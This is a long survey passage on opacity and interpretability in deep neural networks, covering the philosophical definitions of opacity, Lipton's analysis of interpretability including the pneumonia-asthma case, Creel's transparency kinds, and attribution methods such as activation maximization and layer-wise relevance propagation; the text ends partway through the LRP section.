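# The technical and philosophical literature on interpreting and explaining deep neural networks

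## What makes a deep network opaque

A deep neural network is a computer model that passes numbers through many layers of simple units. A learning algorithm sets the strength of the connections between the units from data. Such networks sort medical images and estimate whether a borrower will repay a loan. They often predict very well, but the people who use them, and frequently the people who built them, cannot say why a particular input led to a particular output. This is usually called opacity, which means a person's lack of knowledge of the facts about a system that would explain its behaviour.

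Since about 2016, computer scientists have worked on the problem under the names interpretability and explainable artificial intelligence (XAI). Philosophers have argued over what would count as an explanation of a network, whether anyone can give one, and whether anyone needs to. Authors use the key terms, especially "interpretability" and "transparency", in different ways, but there is much less dispute about how the networks work.

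### How a network computes and learns

A single unit, or neuron, performs a simple calculation. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed function, the activation function, to the total. One common activation function turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result goes to the units of the next layer. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) defines a whole network as the repeated composition of such units. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers, and a network with more than one hidden layer counts as deep.

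A network small enough to write out shows what the pieces do. This one has two inputs, each either 0 or 1, a single hidden layer of two units, and one output:

- $h_1 = \max(0,\ x_1 + x_2)$
- $h_2 = \max(0,\ x_1 + x_2 - 1)$
- $y = h_1 - 2h_2$

If both inputs are 0, then $h_1$, $h_2$ and the output are all 0. If exactly one input is 1, then $h_1$ is 1, $h_2$ is 0, and the output is 1. If both inputs are 1, then $h_1$ is 2, $h_2$ is 1, and the output is 2 − 2 = 0. So the network computes "one or the other, but not both".

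The max is essential here. Without it, the output would be a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, and for any such sum the outputs at (0,0) and (1,1) have the same total as the outputs at (1,0) and (0,1). The task requires the first pair to total 0 and the second to total 2, so no choice of weights will work. Adding layers would not help, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum. The nonlinear step lets networks compute a wider range of functions, and it is also a large part of why big networks are hard to follow.

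In that example a person picked the weights. In practice developers pick the architecture (how many units, in what layers, with which activation function), collect examples with known correct answers, and choose a loss function, which measures how far the network's output is from the correct answer. The squared difference is a common one. The weights start at random values. The algorithm then works out, for each weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight alone moved a little. The list of all these slopes is the gradient. Every weight then takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

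$$w_i^{(n+1)} = w_i^{(n)} - \epsilon \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}$$

Here $n$ is the step number, $L$ is the loss and $\epsilon$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Suppose a unit with one weight of 0.5 and no activation function receives the input 2. It outputs 1, and the correct answer is 3. The squared loss is 4 and its slope with respect to the weight is −8. With a learning rate of 0.05, the weight rises to 0.9, the output rises to 1.8, and the loss falls to 1.44. Training repeats this for all the weights at once, over many examples. The developers then test the network on examples it was not trained on. They accept it if it does well and otherwise change the settings and train again, but no one decides what a particular weight is for at any stage.

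### Why reading the weights is not enough

A trained network remains opaque even though its developer can print out every number in it. The philosopher Carlos Zednik gives several reasons in *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019). The developer chose the architecture and the learning algorithm but not the values of the weights, and so may not know what those values contribute. The weights also interact nonlinearly, so what one weight does depends on the input and on the other weights. Even in the two-input network above, the weight of −2 on $h_2$ makes no difference for three of the four possible inputs, because $h_2$ is zero there, but it determines the output for the fourth. One can list every case for that network, but not for one that takes photographs as input.

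Zednik's third reason is that many deep networks learn to represent abstract properties of their data, and these representations do not correspond neatly to individual weights. This would be a problem even for someone who could hold all the numbers in mind at once. An explanation that cited the representations would probably be more useful than a list of parameters. In the small network, the useful explanation is that the first hidden unit counts the ones and the second cancels the count when it reaches two. Someone has to work this out from the weights, which is hard to do for a large network.

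In *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, Ratti (2026) gives an example from psychiatry. With older methods, a psychiatrist would typically help choose the features that a model uses, such as the thickness of the cortex in a brain scan, and other psychiatrists can check that choice against what their field knows. A convolutional network learns its own features. It moves a small grid of learned weights across the image, takes a weighted sum at each position, and passes the resulting map to later layers. The arithmetic can be inspected, but it is difficult to tell whether the resulting feature reflects anything that matters to psychiatry. Zednik observes that developers are often the first to ask for further explanation, either to show that a system does what it should or to repair it when it does not.

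### Opaque to whom, and when

Later authors keep returning to the definition of opacity that the philosopher Paul Humphreys gave in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2008), a paper about scientific simulations rather than neural networks. He defines a process as opaque to an agent X at a given moment if and only if X does not know at that moment "all of the epistemically relevant elements" of the process.

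Opacity is therefore relative to a person and a time. The same system can be opaque to a loan applicant and much less so to the engineer who maintains it. What counts as relevant also varies from person to person. In Humphreys's example, one reader of a mathematical proof takes a certain step to be part of the justification, while another finds it too trivial to count. Time matters because knowledge grows. Some equations can at present only be solved numerically. Humphreys wrote that if mathematicians found exact solutions to them, the opacity between the model and its application would disappear.

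His stronger notion is essential opacity. A process is essentially opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all the relevant elements of the process. Humphreys held that most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to humans, because the computations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand. He contrasted this with large scientific collaborations, where no single member understands the whole but each understands the part they work on.

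It is less clear how much the word "impossible" rules out. Zednik reads it practically, as depending on the agent's limited time, money and computing power. On that reading, better tools could make some essentially opaque systems less opaque. Humphreys's own phrase, "given the nature of X", could also support a stricter reading. The word "all" also sets a high bar. Humphreys remarked that one could easily define partial opacity, but he did not define it.

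Humphreys later applied the idea to deep networks and called it representational opacity. According to Ratti, the term covers both how a network constructs its model of the data and what that model contains. Humphreys thought this content was distributed. He also thought it was implicit, meaning that a person must make further inferences to find out what a representation refers to.

### Kinds of opacity

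In 2016, Jenna Burrell listed three sources of opacity, which *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) restates as secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy, and scale and complexity. A refused loan can illustrate all three. The bank may keep its model secret from the applicant. If the bank published the model, the applicant might be unable to read code. If the applicant hired an engineer who could, the engineer might still not see how the model's many thousands of weights combined to produce the refusal. Disclosure and expert help would address the first two obstacles but do little about the third.

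Florian Boge (2022) distinguishes two kinds of opacity by what a person fails to know. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* summarises them as h-opacity, which concerns *how* a network learns, and w-opacity, which concerns *what* it learns. If a network sorts scans into cancer and non-cancer, a researcher may be unable to follow how training on the scans changed its weights (h-opacity), and may also not know which features of the scans it relies on (w-opacity). Ratti mentions networks that classify such scans correctly by using non-medical information in the image, an error that researchers call a shortcut. Someone could discover the shortcut while knowing nothing about how training changed the weights. Boge's worry about scientific understanding rests mainly on w-opacity. Anders Søgaard (2023) drew a similar but not identical distinction between not knowing why a network gives a certain output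 for a certain input and not knowing why the training data led to these parameter values.

*Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) classifies opacity by who lacks an explanation and whether anyone could find one. Shallow opacity affects only the people subject to a decision, as when a bank tells a customer that "the system has decided" but could find out the reasons. Müller treats this as a matter of power, and it can happen with any software. Standard opacity also affects experts, as when the programmers of a trained network cannot explain its output even to themselves.

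Deep opacity concerns what a body of data might one day reveal and, despite its name, has little to do with deep networks. Institutions have released databases they judged safely anonymous, and other people then found ways to identify individuals in them. An analyst can know what a given method extracts from a given dataset, but not what future methods will extract or what combining the dataset with other data will reveal. Vincent Müller's concern is privacy, because nobody can give informed consent to uses of their data whose main implications no expert could foresee.

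Stein and Raidl give the most detailed account of opacity in training. They distinguish prediction opacity, which is ignorance of the real-world patterns that a trained network encodes, from learning opacity, which is a lack of understanding of how the weights develop during training. Learning opacity is odd because the algorithm, settings, data and source code give researchers a complete description of the process, yet the results still surprise them. For example, some networks fit noisy training data closely and still predict new cases well. Stein and Raidl trace the difficulty to three properties that training shares with complex systems in nature.

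One source of opacity, according to Stein and Raidl, is sensitivity to the starting point. They illustrate it with a formula from population biology, $x_{n+1} = 4x_n(1 - x_n)$. After ten rounds, a starting value of 0.51 leads to about 0.530, while 0.52 leads to about 0.996. In a network, the relevant starting condition is the rule for drawing the initial random weights. In an experiment by Kaiming He and colleagues (2015), a network trained successfully under one rule but failed to converge under another that differed in a single parameter. Stein and Raidl grant that the comparison depends on what counts as a small change.

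Feedback is another source of opacity. Each weight's update depends on the gradient, which depends on all the current weights and so changes with every step. Stein and Raidl suggest that this feedback may be one reason researchers have struggled to find a workable theory of how the weights of realistic networks develop. Researchers instead generalise from experiments, which carries the usual risks of statistical inference, and some published results about network behaviour have failed to replicate.

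Training is also sensitive to the content and order of the data. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang (2017) made a change to one training image that the eye could not detect, and the retrained network changed its predictions on 16 of 30 test images, which nobody could have foreseen by looking at the altered image.

Stein and Raidl conclude that some opacity may be irreducible, because a learning process without these properties would be fundamentally different. They attribute this opacity to the structure of learning rather than to human cognitive limits. Humphreys's definition makes these two causes hard to separate, because it counts a process as opaque only relative to someone.

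### Where the demand for explanation came from

Much of the pressure for explanations came from decisions about individual people, with credit as the standard example. Vincent Müller points out that a person who asks why the bank turned them down wants reasons that would justify the decision, not just a causal account of it, and some assurance that it did not rest on, say, their being a foreigner. The European Union agreed its General Data Protection Regulation in April 2016, and it took effect in the member states in May 2018. Scholars still dispute how far its "right to explanation" goes and whether anyone could enforce it. The American defence research agency DARPA ran a programme on explainable AI from 2017 to 2021.

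*Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature* (Jacovi, 2023) collected 5,199 papers up to the end of 2022 and found that the number in medicine grew especially fast in 2016, 2018 and 2021. The collection also shows an interest in criminal justice. The ten legal works that its computer science papers cite most include studies of predictive policing, and the ten psychology works they cite most include a rejoinder to *Machine Bias*, an article that charged that software for predicting future criminals was biased against Black people.

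Philosophers came to the subject through computer simulations, which Humphreys and his critics were debating before deep networks became the main case, while computer scientists came to it by building tools to explain classifiers. When the computer scientists in Jacovi's collection cited philosophy, they mostly cited general works on causation and explanation. Ten titles account for 32 per cent of those citations, with *Contrastive Explanation* first and Judea Pearl's *Causality* second. The philosophers in the collection favoured quite different works.

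The two groups' work had begun to connect by 2019. Zednik's paper of that year started from Humphreys's definition and cited the computer scientists Lipton and Montavon, Samek and Müller. *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (2024) credits Andrés Páez, who also published in 2019, with pioneering work on the connection, but reports that nobody had yet systematically linked the debates on XAI and on scientific explanation. The vocabulary can still mislead readers of both literatures. Knoks and Raleigh, in *XAI and philosophical work on explanation*, warn that some authors ask whether a method can explain a network, while others ask whether a network can explain something in the world, such as why a mole is cancerous, and that a single paper may move between the two questions.

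## Lipton on the several meanings of interpretability

Zachary Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that machine learning researchers often declared a model interpretable without explaining what they meant. He reasoned that either everyone agreed on a definition nobody had written down, or the term was ill-defined and the claims only sounded scientific. His reading of the literature convinced him that the term was ill-defined. He published a revised version of the paper in a journal in 2018.

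### What the test score leaves out

The usual way of scoring a model requires only its predictions and the correct answers. Someone who has the score and still asks for an interpretation must care about something the score omits. Lipton thought that, across the literature, people ask for interpretability when good test performance does not ensure good results in the real world. For example, an employer may want a hiring algorithm to be productive, ethical and legal, but nobody knows how to write ethics or legality as a function for the algorithm to maximise. If developers could add these goals to the loss function, they would have less need of an interpretation.

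Lipton found five aims behind the demand for interpretability, including trust, which authors often mentioned. If trust means confidence that a model will perform well, then a sufficiently accurate model is already trustworthy and interpretability adds nothing. But trust may also mean being willing to hand over control, and then it matters which cases the model gets wrong. People lose nothing by relying on a model that errs only where they do, but they need to supervise one that fails on cases they find easy, even if its overall accuracy is the same.

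Researchers also hope that interpreting a model will suggest causal hypotheses for them to test. For example, a regression might reveal a strong association between thalidomide and birth defects. However, the associations a model learns are not guaranteed to be causal, since an unobserved factor may cause both variables.

Informativeness matters when a model advises a person who makes the decision. Lipton compares this to a doctoral student asking her advisor where to submit a paper. If the advisor just names a conference, the student cannot combine his knowledge with her own. Similarly, a diagnostic model could help a doctor more by showing similar past cases than by giving only a label, even if those cases reveal nothing about how the model works.

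Lipton illustrates the need for fair and ethical decision-making with courts that use predictions of reoffending to decide whom to release. The accuracy of these predictions gives little assurance that they do not discriminate by race. The 2016 version also discusses European rules under which people could contest an algorithm's decision. Lipton wrote that this would require explanations whose claims could be shown to be false, and a way to change the decision if they were. He found little published work on this and left the passage out of the journal version's discussion of fairness.

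The remaining aim, transferability, concerns models used in conditions unlike those they were trained in. People sometimes create these conditions by responding to the model. The American credit-scoring company FICO used logistic regression, a simple linear method, and cited interpretability as a reason, but borrowers could still manipulate one of the model's inputs, the debt ratio. A borrower who owes $2,000 against a limit of $4,000 can halve that ratio by getting the limit raised to $8,000, without repaying anything.

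### The pneumonia model

Lipton's main example of a failure of transfer comes from Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). In the mid-1990s, a project set out to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset a network reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (The AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so guessing gives 0.5.)

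The project also tried a method that learns readable rules. It was less accurate, but it produced the surprising rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. If doctors used a model that had learned this pattern to decide on admission, it would recommend sending asthmatic patients home, even though intensive care was the reason they had survived.

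Test scores would not have exposed the problem, because the asthma patients in the test data had received the same intensive care. A model that rated asthma as safe would therefore score higher.

The team knew several ways to correct how a network handled asthma, such as retraining it without the asthmatic patients, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else needed correcting. For example, if pregnant women had also received extra care, a network might have learned that pregnancy was protective. They chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same thing about asthma, but a person could correct it by changing one weight. The team inferred from the rule-based system that the networks must also have learned the asthma pattern. Caruana and colleagues do not report that anyone found it inside a network.

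Caruana and colleagues later analysed 14,199 of the patients with a model that people could read and edit:

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $E[y]$ is the predicted probability of death and $g$ converts it to log odds. Each $f_j$ is a curve that gives the risk score for one feature, such as age, and each $f_{ij}$ does the same for a pair of features. The model adds up the scores. A total of about −2.2 corresponds to a 10 per cent chance of death, and one more point raises this to about 23 per cent. An expert can inspect each curve and redraw or remove it.

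This model reached an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. The old networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same data, so the model gave up very little accuracy. It also learned that asthma lowered risk, and it showed the same odd effect for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two effects that nobody had noticed in the original project. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care, but the curves could not confirm it. Recognizing this sort of error when reading a model requires medical knowledge.

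Whether it is an error depends on how the model is used. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, pointed out that the unrepaired model is correct for an insurer, who wants to know how patients fare under the care they normally get. The model needs repair before a doctor uses it to decide on that care.

### Three senses of transparency

Lipton separates transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which concerns what else one can learn from a model after training. He then identifies three things people mean by transparency.

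A model has *simulatability* if a person can use the input and the parameters to work through every calculation to the prediction in a reasonable time. The two-input network described earlier easily qualifies. A "reasonable" time is partly subjective, though human limits keep the range fairly narrow. Whether a model qualifies also depends on whether one counts the size of the whole model or the work for a single prediction. A decision tree with 20 levels of yes-or-no questions may have over a million endpoints, yet any one case needs at most 20 answers.

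*Decomposability* means that every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. For example, one branch of a decision tree might represent "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". A model with anonymous or heavily processed inputs fails this requirement, even if the rest of it is simple.

*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. For linear models, mathematicians know the shape of the error surface and can prove that training will reach a unique solution, even on new data. Lipton wrote that deep learning had no such guarantee. He added that humans have none of these forms of transparency.

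### Four kinds of post-hoc explanation

People explain their decisions, but the process by which they explain may be separate from the one by which they decide. Any interpretability that humans have is therefore post-hoc. Post-hoc interpretability is attractive because developers can keep an accurate but opaque model and explain it afterwards. Lipton describes four common forms.

One form of explanation is text. In a system by Samantha Krening and colleagues, one model chose actions in a game and a separate model put the strategy into words. The researchers trained the second model to reproduce explanations that human players had given, so it could produce a plausible account that had little to do with why the first model chose its actions.

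Visualization is another way to interpret a model. Researchers at Google altered an image step by step to increase the activation of chosen units in an image classifier. Dog faces appeared throughout the image, probably because the training images included so many animals.

Local explanations cover the model's behaviour near a single input. For example, a saliency map highlights the pixels whose change would most affect the output, but moving one pixel may produce a very different map. LIME, a method by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), fits a small linear model to the opaque model's behaviour around one case. Lipton is more critical of LIME in the journal version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. He argues that its main appeal is that it works on models with no gradient, but people mostly use it on models that have one, where it is unclear what it provides beyond a noisy estimate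 of that gradient. For images, the result may also depend on how the user divides the picture into patches.

An explanation by example shows which cases the network treats as similar. The user records the activity of the hidden layers for a new tumour image and looks for the stored images with the closest activity. Doctors do something similar when they cite case studies to support a treatment.

The 2018 version adds that researchers had discussed what form textual and visual explanations should take and how appealing they were, but had no rigorous standard for whether one was correct. Some simply asked people which explanation they preferred.

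### Linear models against deep networks

Lipton began with the common claim that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not. Because "interpretable" has several senses, one can check the claim for each one.

A large linear model can be less simulatable than a compact neural network. Nobody can work through a weighted sum of 10,000 inputs in a reasonable time, but a person can compute a compact network's output by hand in about a minute.

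For decomposability, his example is a model that predicts flu from vaccination and other facts about a person. The weight on vaccination seems to have an obvious meaning, but its sign can depend on which other features the model includes. The following invented figures show how:

| | Vaccinated | Not vaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 older people | 80 cases among 800 (10%) | 40 cases among 200 (20%) |
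| 1,000 younger people | 2 cases among 200 (1%) | 16 cases among 800 (2%) |
| All 2,000 people | 82 cases among 1,000 (8.2%) | 56 cases among 1,000 (5.6%) |

Vaccination halves the risk in both age groups. But older people catch flu more often and are more likely to be vaccinated, so flu is more common among the vaccinated overall. A linear regression on vaccination alone gives it a weight of +0.026, which becomes −0.055 when the model also includes old age. Both weights are correct for their models, but the positive one does not mean that vaccines cause flu.

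Linear models often need heavily engineered inputs to compete with deep networks, and this too makes the linear models less decomposable. Lipton and two colleagues found such a case in hospital records. Deep networks usually take raw or lightly processed inputs, which people can understand. Lipton concludes that choosing between linear models and deep networks often means trading algorithmic transparency against decomposability. This is too generous to deep networks, because his own definition of decomposability requires intuitive parameters and calculations as well as intuitive inputs, and a deep network's weights are rarely intuitive.

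Linear models are clearly more algorithmically transparent than deep networks. Deep networks have the advantage for some post-hoc methods, because people can visualise the representations in their hidden layers or use them to find similar cases. Lipton granted that linear models had the better record in studying the natural world, but he knew of no theoretical reason why this had to be so.

### His warnings

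Anyone who calls a model interpretable should therefore say in which sense. An author who claims the model is transparent can show this directly. An author who relies on a post-hoc method should state what the explanation is for and give evidence that it serves that purpose.

Lipton also warned that post-hoc explanations can be plausible but false, whether or not anyone intends to mislead, especially when developers tune them to satisfy users. People give misleading explanations too. Journalists and social scientists have reported that talk of "leadership" or "originality" in university admissions often hid racial or gender discrimination. Lipton did not test his warning experimentally, but later researchers ran many experiments on it.

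Lipton was equally wary of insisting on transparency. Some arguments against black boxes would rule out any model that could match or surpass people at complex tasks. Doctors might trust a transparent model more readily even though their patients did worse under it. Cynthia Rudin later challenged the assumption that transparency greatly reduces accuracy, and the pneumonia results support her view, at least for data of that kind.

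### Creel's three kinds of transparency

The philosopher Kathleen Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, divides the subject differently because she is concerned with scientific computing in general. *Functional transparency* is knowing which algorithm a program carries out. *Structural transparency* is knowing how the code carries it out, and *run transparency* is knowing what happened in one run, on particular hardware and data.

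Each can be missing when the others are present. Climate models can lack functional transparency because they accumulate local fixes with no theoretical motivation, which leave scientists unsure what algorithm the whole model follows. Cosmologists found a structural problem when they compared two standard software packages that were supposed to compute the same thing and discovered previously unknown coding errors. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the computer of a balloon-borne telescope, and reading the code would not reveal this.

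Creel objects that Lipton's definition of simulatability may require too little. Following one input through to its output does not make the whole model transparent, since that path might be the only easy one. She thinks her structural transparency keeps what is useful in both simulatability and decomposability. Lipton's algorithmic transparency falls under her functional transparency, which also covers the procedure a network has learned.

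None of Lipton's senses of interpretability corresponds to run transparency, but it was needed in the pneumonia case. The readable rule showed the pattern, but explaining it required knowing how the hospitals had produced the data.

Lipton and Creel classify LIME differently. Lipton calls it a post-hoc explanation, not a form of transparency. Creel counts it as functional transparency about one decision, because a doctor learns which symptoms mattered. She admits that the diagnostic model never builds the short list of symptoms that LIME displays, and even calls the result "an ersatz explanation". The label "transparency" is therefore justified only if the listed symptoms did influence the model's decision, which someone would have to check.

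### One concept or several

A model can have one supposed form of interpretability without another, which supports Lipton's view that the word covers several ideas. A huge linear model, for example, has algorithmic transparency but is too large to be simulatable. A tiny network is simulatable, even though nothing guarantees that training would find its weights.

Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, look for what the ideas have in common. Their survey gives philosophers four tasks: to clarify the notion of interpretability, explain its value, build frameworks for thinking about it, and work out what can reasonably be expected of it. They treat interpretability and explainability as the same thing and define both through understanding. They are drawn to "objectual" understanding, the understanding of a subject matter rather than just of why one event occurred. Such understanding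 can include answers to many kinds of questions, so one would expect the ideas to vary.

They use this to answer the worry that interpretability is merely subjective. A loan applicant and an engineer want different questions answered, but whether somebody has answered a given question properly is a matter of fact. Maya Krishnan would pursue the underlying goals without reference to interpretability. They reply that interpretability may be useful as a means to many different goals, like money.

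A harder problem is that a complete account of a deep network is too complicated to grasp, while a simplified one is partly false. Beisbart and Räz suggest that explanations must be true, but that people can gain understanding from simplified models if they know where the simplifications are wrong. They acknowledge that this is controversial, because some philosophers hold that understanding something is just knowing its explanation. Under their proposal, a list of features from LIME could help a doctor understand a diagnosis without explaining it.

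Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, sorts requests for explanation by what someone wants explained and what information the explanation may use. The term "post-hoc" covers both an auditor who can only submit inputs and observe outputs and one who has all the weights but no record of the training, because both work after training has finished. Räz's scheme separates them by the information they can use. Under the same scheme, an applicant who has no interest in the network's weights for their own sake may still need an explanation of her refusal that draws on them.

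Interpretability is probably one loose concept, understanding a model, with many possible objects and methods. Confusion starts when someone shows that a model is interpretable in one sense and claims the benefits of another, for example by showing that a model is linear and concluding that its weights reveal causes. Lipton's rule about naming the sense is needed whether interpretability is one concept or several, because "people can understand it" doesn't specify which part they can understand, or how well.

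### The terms in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has not settled the vocabulary. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports interviews with 15 practitioners. Seven treated "interpretability" and "explainability" as interchangeable. Ten took interpretability to mean understanding the model itself, including its inner workings. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) distinguishes the terms but then uses them interchangeably. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that authors treat the terms as the same or different depending on the use case.

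Authors who distinguish interpretability from explainability disagree about how to do so. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, define interpretability as the ability to understand or approximate a model's inner workings, and explainability as the ability to connect that interpretation to existing scientific knowledge. By these definitions, a model must be at least partly interpretable before anyone can explain it. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) uses "explainability" to mean insight from outside the model, which need not reveal its internal mechanisms. A method that treats the network as a black box could therefore provide explainability in the second sense but not in the first. Gambhir and colleagues leave open whether their definitions are good ones.

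Later papers use even Lipton's own terms with different meanings. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) adopts his three senses of transparency but uses "algorithmic transparency" to describe the calculation from input to output, whereas he used it to describe the training procedure. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) uses "simulatability" to mean the degree to which someone can predict a model's outputs when given its explanations, without having to follow any of the calculation.

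The most ambitious attempt to fix a definition comes from Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*. They represent the model as a function $m$, the user's own reasoning as a function $h$, and the translation from the model's variables into human terms as $\tau$. The model is interpretable to that user if, for every input $x$,

$$\tau(m(x)) = h(\tau(x))$$

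Suppose a model labels pictures of digits as even or odd. The user can run the model and translate its output into words, or she can translate the input into words ("this is a one") and work out the answer herself. If the two answers always agree, the model is interpretable to her. If they agree on only some inputs, it is partly interpretable. Checking every input is impossible in practice even for a small image, since 100 black-or-white pixels allow about $10^{30}$ pictures. Barbiero and colleagues therefore propose designing models around a small number of concepts that a person can check.

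Their definition usefully refers to a user and allows for degrees, but it compares only the user's answers with the model's, not how each reaches them. A radiologist who agreed with an opaque model on every possible scan would satisfy it, even if she had no idea how the model worked.

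## Montavon, Samek and Müller on explaining a decision by its input features

Lipton wanted anyone who calls a model interpretable to say in which sense. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2018) do so at the start of their tutorial, *Methods for interpreting and understanding deep neural networks*. All their methods are post-hoc, because they start from a network that is already trained. The authors aim for a "functional" understanding, which characterises how the network's outputs depend on its inputs, without trying to describe its inner workings or internal representations.

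Montavon, Samek and Müller distinguish interpretation from explanation. An interpretation translates an abstract concept into something people can look at or read. An image classifier represents the concept "boat" only as the activity of one output neuron, and a picture of a typical boat, generated from that neuron, would interpret the concept. An explanation is the collection of input features that contributed to a single decision, usually with a relevance score for each. If the features are pixels, the scores form a heatmap.

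The definition leaves open what counts as contributing, and much of the disagreement between methods is about that. It also assumes that people can read the input features. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, a later review from the same group, describe a case where they could not. They trained a network to tell male from female speakers using the raw sound wave, with 8,000 numbers per recording. The heatmaps showed that the network relied on the outer edge of the wave, which means little to people. They then trained a different network on spectrograms of the recordings, which show how much sound there is at each frequency over time. Its heatmaps highlighted the lowest frequencies for male speakers and the harmonics just above them for female speakers, which fits earlier research on voices. Accuracy rose from about 92 to 96 per cent. However,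 the readable heatmaps explain only the second network.

### Building a typical input

The tutorial's method for interpreting a concept is activation maximization. It keeps the trained weights fixed and adjusts the input, following the gradient uphill until the network responds as strongly as possible to the chosen class $\omega_c$:

$$\max_x\ \log p(\omega_c \mid x) - \lambda \|x\|^2$$

The first term is the log probability the network assigns to the class. The second penalizes inputs far from zero, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. For photographs, the result is a mostly grey image with a few edges and patches of colour. The network assigns it to the class with high probability, but it looks unnatural.

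To get more realistic pictures, one can replace the penalty with a model of the data, $p(x)$, which is high for inputs that resemble real ones:

$$\max_x\ \log p(\omega_c \mid x) + \log p(x)$$

By Bayes' rule, $p(x \mid \omega_c)$ equals $p(\omega_c \mid x)\,p(x)$ divided by $p(\omega_c)$, which does not depend on $x$. So if both models are accurate, the search finds the most likely input for that class. Another option is to train a generator that turns short codes into realistic images, then search over the codes.

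Montavon and colleagues tried all of these on a network that reads handwritten digits. The network classified every prototype with full certainty, but only those made with a data model or a generator looked sharp and realistic. The realism therefore came from the added model, so it is not evidence about the classifier and can even hide the classifier's faults. Samek and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which the preferred images for "dumbbell" always had an arm attached, so the neuron evidently responded to arms as well. A strong model of dumbbell photographs might have added the arm by itself, and the researchers could not then have drawn that conclusion. The tutorial therefore recommends a weak data model for checking a network and an accurate one for learning about a concept that the network already predicts correctly.

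A class can also have several typical forms, so no single prototype represents them all. Adding a penalty for distance from a particular input $x_0$ gives a prototype near that input, but as the penalty grows, the prototype becomes $x_0$ itself. It is then more useful to ask which features of $x_0$ make it an example of the class, which the tutorial calls explanation.

### Scores from the gradient

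Let $f(x)$ be the network's score for a class, taken just before the last step that converts scores into probabilities. Sensitivity analysis gives each input feature the square of its slope:

$$R_i = \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^2$$

Any software that trains networks can compute these scores. But they add up to the squared length of the gradient, so they explain how steep the function is rather than its value. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, give the example of a photograph of a scooter. Sensitivity analysis gives high scores to parts of the empty street, which did not make the network recognise a scooter, because putting something like a motorbike there would raise the network's score for "scooter".

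To divide up the value itself, one can compare the input with a root point $\tilde{x}$, an input for which $f$ is zero. A first-order Taylor expansion, which treats the function as a flat plane near that point, gives

$$R_i = \left.\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|_{x=\tilde{x}} (x_i - \tilde{x}_i)$$

This generally leaves a remainder, because the function curves. An exception is a network without biases that uses only weighted sums and the max-with-zero activation (ReLU). Doubling its input doubles its output, so the linear region containing $x$ extends to the origin. If the root point is chosen just beside the origin, the remainder disappears and each score becomes the gradient times the input, $R_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} x_i$. A feature then gets relevance only if it is present and the output is sensitive to it.

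On handwritten digits, 38 per cent of the relevance from this method was negative. Montavon and colleagues thought this was far more than the share of pixels that actually count against the digit, though they did not measure that share. They blamed the root point, an almost blank image too unlike the digit to be a helpful comparison. Noisy gradients are another problem in deep networks. When Samek and colleagues fed a network successive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell, the gradient of the "barbell" score fluctuated much faster than the score did.

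### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Sebastian Bach and colleagues, including all three authors of the tutorial, introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in 2015. It starts with an ordinary run of the network, in which the software records every activation. It then passes the output score back through the layers, rather like current through a circuit. Write $R_k$ for the relevance of neuron $k$ and $R_{j \leftarrow k}$ for the part that goes from $k$ to neuron $j$ in the layer below. Each neuron hands down everything it has received, and each neuron below adds up what arrives:

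$$\sum_j R_{j \leftarrow k} = R_k \qquad\qquad R_j = \sum_k R_{j \leftarrow k}$$

The total therefore stays the same from layer to layer, and the scores of the input features add up to $f(x)$.

Conservation alone does not settle who gets what. A rule that gave everything to the first pixel would conserve relevance too. The tutorial's main proposal, the alpha-beta rule, treats the inputs that excited a neuron separately from those that inhibited it. Let $a_j$ be the activation of the lower neuron, and let $w_{jk}^+$ and $w_{jk}^-$ be the positive and negative parts of the weight from $j$ to $k$. Neuron $j$ then has these shares of the excitation and the inhibition that reach $k$:

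$$s_{jk}^+ = \frac{a_j w_{jk}^+}{\sum_i a_i w_{ik}^+} \qquad\qquad s_{jk}^- = \frac{a_j w_{jk}^-}{\sum_i a_i w_{ik}^-}$$

The relevance that $k$ passes down to $j$ is

$$R_{j \leftarrow k} = (\alpha s_{jk}^+ - \beta s_{jk}^-)\, R_k$$

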